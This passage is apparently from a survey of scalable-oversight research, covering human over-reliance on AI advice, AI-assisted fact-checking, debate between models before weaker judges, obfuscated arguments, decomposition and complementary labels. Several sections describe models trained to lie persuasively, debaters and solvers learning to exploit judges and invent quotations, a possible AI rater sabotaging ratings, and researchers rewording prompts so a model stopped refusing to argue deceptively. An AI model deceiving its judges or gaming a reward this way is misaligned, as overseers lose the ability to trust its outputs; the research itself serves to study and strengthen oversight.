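Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question a model, and the results fit this pattern. The model's direct answers were right three times as often as they were wrong, so the multiplier was 3. Participants reached the right answer in about 82% of the cases where the model was right, so to outscore the model they needed to overrule it in more than 54% of the cases where it was wrong. They did so in only 37.5% of those cases, so they scored lower than the model.

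The same thing has happened in many other settings. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams usually fell short of the AI when the AI was the stronger partner, and beat both partners when the person was. (Among the studies from 2022 and 2023, there was no overall effect in either direction.)

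The formula gives all errors equal weight. A developer who worries mainly about letting dangerous output through might accept a lower total score in return for a higher r. But an evaluator who accepts nearly everything cannot protect against dangerous output, even if the total score is high. Researchers call this over-reliance, which means trusting an assistant more than its accuracy on the case at hand justifies. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice.

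### What to show the evaluator, and when to ask

One way around this problem is to consult people only where the AI is weak. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish rater assistance, in which a person judges with an AI's help, from hybridization, in which people and an AI judge separately and a rule determines whose judgement to use. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried both on a realistic task, checking whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate.

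The researchers' AI rater splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. The researchers also recruited people online without testing their fact-checking skill. Individually, these people were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

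On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the human vote scored 71.3%. Using the human verdict for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts out of 1,918. The gain depends on the AI's confidence being lower when it is more likely to be wrong, which is not the case for many models. The team also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

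The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it found difficult. They showed different groups of about 72 people different parts of its output. These were the main results on the 280 sentences, compared with people who had no help:

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
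| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| All of these with confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |

People who saw the reasoning and verdict along with the evidence were correct about 86% of the time when the AI was correct, the best result for any group. But they did significantly worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A verdict led to clear over-reliance only when it came with a confidence score or a line of reasoning.

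Search results with quotations were the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. When the AI's verdict was right, they raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with them and 61.5% without help, a difference too small to mean much. One explanation is that people had to reach their own conclusion. Another, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge, is that the AI sometimes collected sound evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so people who saw only the evidence were not seeing bad help. Either way, a developer might do better to show the AI's evidence without its conclusion. An ordinary critique, by contrast, starts from the claim that something is wrong.

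The formula shows why this help worked only on the difficult sentences. On those, the AI was right about one and a half times as often as it was wrong. With quotations, people agreed with it in 79.3% of the cases where it was right, so to score higher than the AI they had to overrule it in about 32% of the cases where it was wrong. They overruled it in 64%. Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right seven times as often as it was wrong. If people had agreed with it there in the same share of the cases where it was right, they would have scored lower than the AI even if they had caught all its mistakes.

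A larger group with the same search results and quotations reached 84.5% on the difficult sentences by majority vote, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Not all of this improvement came from the quotations. Many participants had practised in earlier rounds, and in a later round, practised people without any help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3% with fewer votes per sentence. By then the quotations made no measurable difference, and seeing the full output with its verdict and confidence score made people less accurate. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore make them less accurate once they have learned the task.

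These findings agree with earlier work on AI explanations. Jain and colleagues cite studies including Bansal and colleagues' *Does the whole exceed its parts?* (2021) as evidence that explanations and confidence scores do not reliably help people judge when to trust an AI, and can make over-reliance worse. An explanation can be as convincing for a wrong answer as for a right one, so it can raise trust without raising accuracy. Explanations that argue for more than one answer reduce over-reliance, but they also make people reject more good advice. Quotations without a verdict seem to have avoided that trade-off, at least among inexperienced people on this one task.

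If AI raters keep improving, the group of sentences on which people do better may disappear. Jain and colleagues argue for keeping people involved anyway, because AI abilities are uneven, an AI rater might one day sabotage the ratings, and people are the source of information about what people value. A commenter on Bridgers and colleagues' post disputed the argument about values, writing that people contradict themselves and that an AI good enough to predict a human committee's decision could use the prediction without convening the committee. Bridgers and colleagues replied that someone would still have to check the predictions. That justifies some human checking, but perhaps only occasional checks of the AI rater instead of a person judging each output. The fact-checking results support only the point about uneven abilities, since the task involved neither sabotage nor disputed values.

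### Seeing the answer first

In most oversight, the evaluator knows what the model has claimed before starting to check it. Recchia and colleagues studied the effect of knowing the claim beforehand in the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions came from the same four fields as those in the conversation experiment.

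For each question, participants first said how likely they thought each option was. They then read an answer by GPT-4, with its reasoning, and knew that these answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In fact, 75% were correct. Half of the participants also received six questions to research that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Everyone then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online, without using AI, and gave a final probability.

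The research questions did not help. People who had them got 73% of answers right, and people who did not got 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither group beat GPT-4. Experts later examined the research questions for the 12 problems that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged only 39% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the share was only 55%. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this assistant than against research guidance in general.

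The participants' own research had a more worrying effect. After 20 minutes of checking, they were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The research did some good, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Participants' notes suggest that confidence rose because many treated a failure to find anything against the answer as support for it. One, who accepted a wrong answer, wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The same thing happened in a second wave of the experiment, in which 39 participants could earn $15 for each correct answer on top of their pay of $17.50 per question.

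Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of that group. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have pulled people's scores towards its own accuracy, which helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. This would need testing, because the group had only ten people and the team had not assigned them to it at random.

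A common remedy for over-reliance is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's advice, and Jain and colleagues cite evidence that this can work. It was not enough here. Participants recorded an initial probability for every question before doing any research, so most had little to commit to. A stricter version would have them finish their research before seeing the answer. That is possible when the output is a choice between two options, but someone checking a long program or report has to read it. Recchia and colleagues add that hiding the output may not help if evaluators can guess what a model would say. For example, people asked to confirm that a generally reliable model is safe may expect the answer to be yes.

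Another option is to weaken the first impression by presenting the case for the other answer. In the earlier experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues showed half of the participants the model's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. These participants moved less towards the model's own answer and were more often right when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, but the planned analysis found no reliable overall benefit.

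## Letting two models argue before a less informed judge

Recchia and colleagues showed people opposing arguments that did not respond to each other. In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and attack each other's case, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right. Unlike a critic, which only comments on another model's answer, a debater also defends its own. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models. Each model earns a reward for convincing the judge, so a model that makes a false claim risks having an equally capable opponent expose it.

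### The rules of a debate

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) sets out detailed rules for debate and tests them mainly with human debaters, who stand in for future models. Each question is about a science-fiction story and has two possible answers, one of them correct. Only the debaters, not the judge, can read the story.

1. The software randomly assigns an answer to each debater. The judge reads the question and says how probable each answer seems.
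2. The debaters write their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. A statement can have up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotation. The software highlights text that really comes from the story, so a debater cannot invent a quotation.
3. The judge asks questions or comments, and updates the probabilities. The debaters then reply in turn. The judge sees neither reply until both are ready, because a debater who is lying often takes longer to write.
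4. After each round the judge either asks for another or stops. When the judge stops, the current probabilities become the verdict.

The judge's score is

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability the judge gives the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A debater's score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to that debater's answer. Suppose the judge asks for two extra rounds and ends up 80% sure of the correct answer. The judge scores −0.42, the honest debater −0.32 and the dishonest one −2.32. If the judge were 80% sure of the wrong answer, the judge would score −2.42. This formula gives judges the best average score when they report what they really believe. The small charge for each round discourages them from continuing until the debaters have quoted most of the story.

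Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the expert. Michael and colleagues gave the consultant twice each debater's character limit, so that judges could read as much per round as in a debate. They intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one model learns to satisfy a person who cannot check its claims.

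### Why lying should be harder than exposing a lie

Debate favours the truth only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", a phrase Michael and colleagues take from the original proposal. This is plausible when the debaters are arguing about a story hidden from the judge. If one debater falsely claims that a character never left the ship, the opponent can quote the line where she walks out. The liar must then explain that line away without contradicting the rest of the story, while the honest debater only needs one good quotation.

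The assumption can fail if the judge doesn't understand the refutation or already holds a mistaken belief that the liar can appeal to. It can also fail if the honest debater knows that the answer is wrong but can't find the flaw in the argument for it, or if both sides produce arguments too complicated for the judge to follow. Michael and colleagues hope that a judge in this position would at least report being unsure, but their judges were consistently overconfident when they reported 90% confidence or more.

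Experiments can also make debate look better than it is. If the person defending the wrong answer misses the most convincing lie, the judge will be right more often than against a better liar. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. It is hard to rule out by reading transcripts, because a researcher would have to invent the better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

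### Human judges and hidden stories

The earliest human tests with long texts found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for each of two answers to questions from QuALITY, a set of long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. The 194 judges were online workers who had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotations the writers had picked, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Judges did best with the quotations but no arguments, and worst with only the story. This fits Jain and colleagues' later finding that quotations helped fact-checkers most when shown without a verdict.

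The writers had not answered one another, which might have been the problem, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues added a counter-argument to each argument. The judges were the better half of a pool of 32 freelancers and had up to five minutes for each judgement. They chose correctly 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% with just the story and quotations, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both experiments the judges could look at the story themselves but could not ask the writers anything.

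Michael and colleagues changed both of those conditions. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. They also ran the experiment with GPT-4 as the debater or consultant, always with human judges:

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Judges' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
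| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between GPT-4 models | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

In the human debates, judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average. Some questions were faulty, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even a reader of the whole story would have scored about 92.5%. Judges without any help would have had to guess. Measured from that baseline, debate closed about 80% of the expert gap and consultancy about 56%. The scores in the table also depend on the number of rounds and the judge's confidence. A judge who flipped a coin at the start would score −1, which is better than the average in every condition except debate between people.

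The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helped. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and nobody else was there to quote it. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round. Better debaters and more patient judges might avoid many of these mistakes, although better debaters would also be better at lying. The results come from a small group, and the researchers added the consultancy condition months after starting to collect debates, so debate's ten-point advantage could be somewhat too large or too small.

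GPT-4 showed no such advantage because it was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. They could often catch its clumsy lies, but still had doubts when it was honest. It also quoted less than half as much evidence as people did.

By 2024, models were good enough for researchers to test what happens as debaters become more persuasive. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again hid the story from the judges and gave the debaters a tool that verified their quotations from it. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. For language-model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, while making consultants more persuasive lowered it.

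The fall in consultancy needs careful interpretation because the model judge in earlier work believed the consultant about 90% of the time, according to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. When the consultant is wrong in half of the cases, such a judge is right 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of the time, however good the consultant's evidence is. Michael and his colleagues therefore trained a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that model judges still became more accurate when debaters had trained to win by debating copies of themselves, but not when consultants had trained to persuade.

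### Judges who already have an opinion

People already have opinions about vaccines, unlike an unfamiliar science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs to judge claims about COVID-19. Models argued for and against each claim and could cite evidence, but the judges could not open the underlying articles. Rahman and colleagues concluded that debate helped people assess the claims, and they extended the work to climate claims using only models as judges.

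Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested the effect of prior beliefs with 507 people. Each participant chose between two statements about a little-known technology, then chose again after hearing two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate them, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief that could mislead them about the specific statements. For example, someone who wrongly believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to think that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

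After reading a debate, people were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. But the debate group started 10 points lower than the consultant group. If its members had ignored the debate and flipped a coin, their accuracy would have risen to 50% on average, which is more than half of the gain. The remaining 7.6 points are far less than the gain in the experiments with hidden stories. Carro and colleagues' judges had no verified quotations and could not question the debaters, and many started out believing something false.

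Judges' confidence after the debate was a rough guide to their accuracy. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgements with at least 85% confidence, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but this left 27.6% of the judgements. These figures include people from an experiment in which judges later discussed the debate as a group.

### When the judge can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker models to judge stronger ones. They compared debate with consultancy and with the judge answering alone. Debate beat both alternatives when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem, debate still beat consultancy but did not consistently beat the judge answering alone.

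Comparing debate with the judge answering alone matters because consultancy can make a judge less accurate. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time alone, 60% with a consultant and 68% after a debate. Debate beats consultancy by eight points, but the judge would have done better without hearing any arguments. Consultancy is also an artificial condition, because developers do not normally instruct a model to defend an answer it would otherwise rate as wrong.

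As in sandwiching, hiding a text from the judge is an easier test than using a judge who reasons less well, because the judge can follow the decisive sentence once a debater quotes it. A judge of a mathematical proof may see every line and still be unable to tell which one is invalid. The honest debater can point to that line, but the opponent can insist that it is valid, and the judge needs some mathematics to decide between them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage in the story experiments weakened when the judge could see the passage, so some of the benefit seems to have come from finding evidence rather than from helping the judge reason about it.

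Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles without hiding any information from the judge. One model, the proposer, gave an answer, and a second model argued for or against it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer alone, so no model had to argue for an answer it considered wrong. For three of the five pairs of models, debate raised the judge's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points and lowered its false approval rate by 7 to 10 points. Debate made no difference for the other two pairs.

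In the three successful pairs, the second model was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the second model was only about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs, and the successful ones were also the most capable. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so a single critique achieved nearly all of the improvement with less computation.

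Carro and colleagues' results with model judges also suggest that a judge must be able to follow the argument to benefit from a debate. When the judges had no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be chance. The very small Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, roughly the score expected from guessing. These models mostly knew the right answer before the debate, so the dishonest debater had more chances to change their answers than the honest one did.

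### Judges who could not code

Researchers at New York University tried to create a real gap in understanding by asking people with no programming experience to judge questions about code. David Rein describes the attempt in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024). Judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to choose the correct output with the help of a search engine and either a debate or a consultant. Five people took part in two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies.

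In the first pilot, GPT-4 Turbo argued about easy programs, and judges were right in eight of ten debates and all ten consultancies. In the second, Claude 3 Opus argued about harder programs, and judges were right in eight debates and nine consultancies. Ten sessions are far too few to compare the methods, but they did show that models acting as consultants rarely fooled the judges, which Rein took as a sign that the experiment was not working.

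One program counted the sentences that began with the word "I". For the input "Hello world", the correct output was 0. A consultant assigned to defend 1 claimed that the input met the condition through an "abstract" logic, and the judge, who knew no programming, saw that it was making excuses. Claude 3 Opus refused to help whenever the instructions hinted at misleading someone, so the team had to remove those hints. On easy questions it often refused or switched sides. On harder questions it argued for wrong answers more willingly, but the model defending the right answer also made more mistakes.

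The team stopped because it could not produce a competent liar and a competent opponent together. Rein did not regard this as evidence against debate. He thought the work needed models trained to mislead, or models without the training that makes them refuse. The judges' behaviour would also have been a problem, because they rarely used the search engine, and some searched for the name of a variable, which means nothing outside the program. If the judges had no way to look things up, a better liar could have invented consistent but false rules for the programming language, and they would have had little chance of noticing.

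### Training models to debate

Most of these experiments used debate only to help a judge reach a verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used the verdicts as training rewards. One model wrote solutions to mathematics problems and, in a second role, argued that each was wrong. A weaker judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, for example, the solver received 0.75 and the opponent 0.25. The judge did not change during training, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

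Without an opponent, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge, so its reward rose while its answers became less accurate. With an opponent, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held steady after peaking at 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without an opponent, and a model trained on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. The steady accuracy may matter more than the two-point gain, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

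The opponent also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit objections to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it voted, the opponent invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made this weaker judge more reliable, though it had not helped the stronger one. So replies may matter more when the judge is too weak to check claims without them.

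Kenton and colleagues also trained the opponent to judge solutions itself, using the correct answers, and it learned to do this accurately. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the weaker judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. A model can therefore tell whether an answer is right and still struggle to persuade a judge, which bears directly on whether truth has an advantage. They suspect that the judge changed its verdict too rarely, or judged too inconsistently, for the opponent to learn from it.

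### A false step that nobody can find

Even a patient and unbiased judge can fail if the honest debater cannot find the error. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many smaller claims, only one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) uses an example about prime numbers from Barnes's 2020 work. Suppose the first debater claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, meaning it is divisible only by 1 and itself. The debater splits all the smaller numbers that would need checking into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. In fact the number is the product of two huge primes, so one of the 1,000 claims is false. The second debater can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal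 the divisors, and no known method would find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The second debater can only guess which range to dispute, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the false claim.

The judge has no good rule for such a case. Accepting every argument in which the opponent cannot find a flaw would let a debater win by making flaws hard to find, but rejecting every long argument that the opponent merely doubts would throw out sound ones.

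In prover–estimator debate, the prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the second debater, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The prover breaks that smaller claim up in turn, and the debate continues until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge. The estimator only has to choose probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong, so it no longer has to find the false claim.

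In the example, the estimator can give each claim a probability of 99.9%. The prover can't identify the false claim either, so it cannot profitably challenge any of these probabilities. If it bets that a randomly chosen claim is true, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, which averages to zero. But if the claims were independent, the chance that all 1,000 were true would be 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the prover can no longer present its conclusion as certain.

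The same arithmetic can weaken an honest argument. If all 1,000 claims are true but nobody can be more than 99.9% sure of each, confidence in the conclusion also drops to 37%. The guarantee therefore applies only when the honest debater has a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its parts shift slightly. An argument with several independent lines of support might be stable, while one that fails if any step is wrong might not be. With a stable argument, an honest debater can win using about as much computing power as its opponent. Nobody yet knows how many of the claims people want to check have stable arguments.

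The guarantee also depends on correct human judgements at the end. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal analyses of debate usually treat people's judgements as the definition of what is correct. Its own guarantees, for a different protocol, account for how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Someone would still have to measure both rates for each kind of task, and a systematic error could make them much higher on the claims a dishonest model chooses.

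Finally, the proof describes what happens when both sides play well, but training may not teach them to. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to play prover–estimator games and found that they did not learn the honest strategies. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others ended up playing in ways that gave the judge no useful information.

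## Splitting the judgement and pooling partial knowledge

Prover–estimator debate breaks a claim into smaller ones until a person can judge them. When nobody can reliably judge a whole piece of work, developers can also split it into parts that people can judge and combine the results, without having two models argue. Researchers call this splitting and combining decomposition. It works only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole and correct answers about the parts lead to a correct answer about the whole.

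### Summarising a book in pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used decomposition to train GPT-3 to summarise novels. To judge a summary of a novel, a person normally has to read the novel, which took their labellers more than 12 hours. Writing a summary took another hour. The team replaced this with tasks that took less than a fiftieth of the time:

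1. Software cuts the book into short passages, about 200 for an average book.
2. The model summarises each passage. It also sees its summaries of earlier passages, which give it some of the story so far.
3. The software joins 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarises the result.
4. The model repeats this, usually for two more rounds, until one summary covers the whole book.

Labellers wrote example summaries for tasks at different levels and compared pairs of the model's summaries. The team trained the model on both kinds of data, much as in ordinary RLHF. The final test used 40 popular books published in 2020, after GPT-3's training data ended. Two labellers read each book in full and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries also scored 5 or 6, but the model's summaries were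 much worse on average.

Summaries of whole books also scored well below the summaries at any single level, because errors accumulated from one level to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Labellers at the next level judged the model's summary against the text it had been given, which was a set of earlier summaries. A labeller who saw the proposal there would be right to expect it in the new summary too, so the mistake could reach the final summary even if every later judgement was correct.

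A fact usually passes through four summaries. If each has a 5% chance of distorting it, the fact survives intact with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Wu and colleagues thought letting labellers consult the book might help, but this would have made the work harder, and their models could not read enough text at once. They also found that labellers agreed with one another less when working from less coherent summaries, so the training data was probably worse near the top, where the errors had built up. However, the intermediate summaries often let someone who doubts a statement trace it back to the original passage.

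Omissions are harder to fix. A character's resentment may build up through small details, none of them important enough to include in a chapter summary. The book summary would then miss a main theme even if every chapter summary were good.

### Parts that leave out the question

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested decomposition with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. The model split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them, passed those it was unsure about to online workers, and then combined all the answers. The team used 122 questions that had been difficult for the model, drawn from eight datasets, so each dataset's result rests on few questions.

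Accuracy rose by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts, where people received almost half of the smaller questions. It rose by 25 points on QuALITY's long stories, but there the model sent people only 0.5% of the smaller questions, so they can't have contributed much. On GPQA's science questions, accuracy fell by 42 points.

There was no gain on three datasets about detecting deception. The model had split the conversations by topic. For example, it turned a conversation in which an AI gave gardening advice into questions that were only about gardening. People could have answered all of them correctly without judging whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

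Even a good split can leave a part that nobody can judge well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much one experiment reveals about whether an AI is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). Experts may disagree about this even when they agree about how the experiment went. Splitting the task still helps if that judgement is easier than judging the AI's overall safety. Wu and colleagues left open which tasks people can usefully split, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists the question as open.

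### Turning a request into choices

Decomposition can also help people say what they want before a model starts work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* applies it to someone who wants a website but knows little about software. The model divides the request into five areas, including core functions, business rules and design, and then into smaller topics. For each topic, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them. Users can also answer that they don't care or don't know. The model summarises the answers, uses them to revise the remaining topics, and finally writes a requirements document.

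In one case, a person wanted a tool to detect when a website was slow. One of the model's questions was whether "slow" should refer to the time until the main content appears or the time until the server first responds, and the recommended answer was to let the system decide. The person accepted that recommendation and another about how sensitive the alerts should be, and chose for themselves only which countries to cover. Such questions are easy to answer, but they make it easy to leave decisions to the model. A user who only picks from options may also never mention a requirement that the questions don't cover.

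The main results come from simulated users, and language models also took the place of the expert evaluators. The researchers had a model describe 37 real websites, and treated each description as what the user wanted. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, read the description and played the part of a non-expert. A third model then checked the finished document against a list of requirements that a model had drawn from the description. The score is the share of requirements the document met:

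| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Structured choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The 54% improvement in the paper's abstract is the relative gain over free conversation with Gemini, the lowest score in the table. With Claude, the gain over the coding tool was only two points. Even the best score left a third of the requirements unmet. The abstract also describes the non-experts' documents as "expert-level", but nobody compared them with documents written under an expert's supervision, so the results don't show how much of the gap with experts was closed.

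To check the simulation, the researchers had human annotators stand in for the user on a sample of questions. The annotators agreed with one another on 72% of the questions, and DeepSeek-R1 matched their answers 68% of the time. The researchers also hired one non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. The scores rose as this person answered more questions, but one person cannot show how well the method would work for others. The researchers also warn that an early misunderstanding can shape all the later questions, much as a mistaken passage summary can affect the rest of a book summary.

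### Specialists who can only rule answers out

A cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows how to measure a model's accuracy from judgements like this.

Suppose each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. Software picks one answer at random and asks the specialist in that field whether the answer is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, while a "no" gives what researchers call a complementary label, which rules out that one answer. Let A be the model's accuracy and r the share of complementary labels that rule out the answer the model gave.

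If the model is right, a specialist who makes no mistakes never rules out its answer. If it is wrong, the ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong answers, so it matches the model's answer with probability 1/(K − 1). The model is wrong in a share 1 − A of cases, which gives

r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

With four options, if specialists rule out the model's answer 10% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%, and this estimate doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer to any question.

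The price is lower precision. Variance measures how much an estimate would change from one sample to the next, and for n labels of each kind it is

Ordinary labels: A(1 − A) / n = 0.7 × 0.3 / n = 0.21 / n

Complementary labels: (K − 1)² × r(1 − r) / n = 9 × 0.1 × 0.9 / n = 0.81 / n

It therefore takes about 3.9 complementary labels (0.81/0.21) to match the precision of one ordinary label. In general the number is 1 + (K − 2)/A, which grows quickly when there are many options (K) and accuracy (A) is low. In one test, a model had to assign Japanese companies to one of 16 industries and was right only about 20% of the time. At that accuracy, it would take about 71 complementary labels to match one ordinary label.

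Developers can combine the estimates from both kinds of label, giving more weight to the more precise one. On American medical exam questions, 300 ordinary labels gave an estimate with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and adding 900 complementary labels reduced this to 1.1. However, the labels in all these tests were generated from known answers, without specialists, so the tests show that the arithmetic works but not that real specialists would be reliable enough.

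### When the ruled-out answer is not random

The formula assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out. If people instead choose which answer to reject, and pick the most tempting wrong one, a model that makes a mistake is likely to have chosen the same answer. Suppose a model is 70% accurate and its wrong answers match the rejected option two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. Its answer is then ruled out in 20% of cases, and the formula estimates its accuracy at only 40%. If people reject obviously silly answers that the model also avoids, and the match rate falls to one-sixth, the formula estimates the same model's accuracy at 85%. Collecting more labels does not correct either error.

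If software chooses the option, this problem goes away, but specialists can still make mistakes. If 5% of the complementary labels rule out the correct answer, r rises from 0.10 to 0.13 in the same example, and the estimate falls from 70% to 61%.

Some evidence comes from real people labelling much simpler material. *CLImage* (2023) collected complementary labels for pictures and found mistakes and bias, and the mistakes undermined most existing methods for training on such labels. As *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) explains, workers saw four possible labels for a picture and had to pick a wrong one. On a dataset with ten kinds of object, they ruled out the correct label about 3.9% of the time. They used the ten labels fairly evenly overall, but this doesn't show that they chose randomly for each picture. The totals could still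 be even if, for example, they rejected "ship" for every cat and "cat" for every ship.

The method also needs questions with a fixed list of answers. The researchers suggest that some open-ended problems can be put in this form. For instance, when a large online service fails, the engineers for each component can say whether the fault is in their component.

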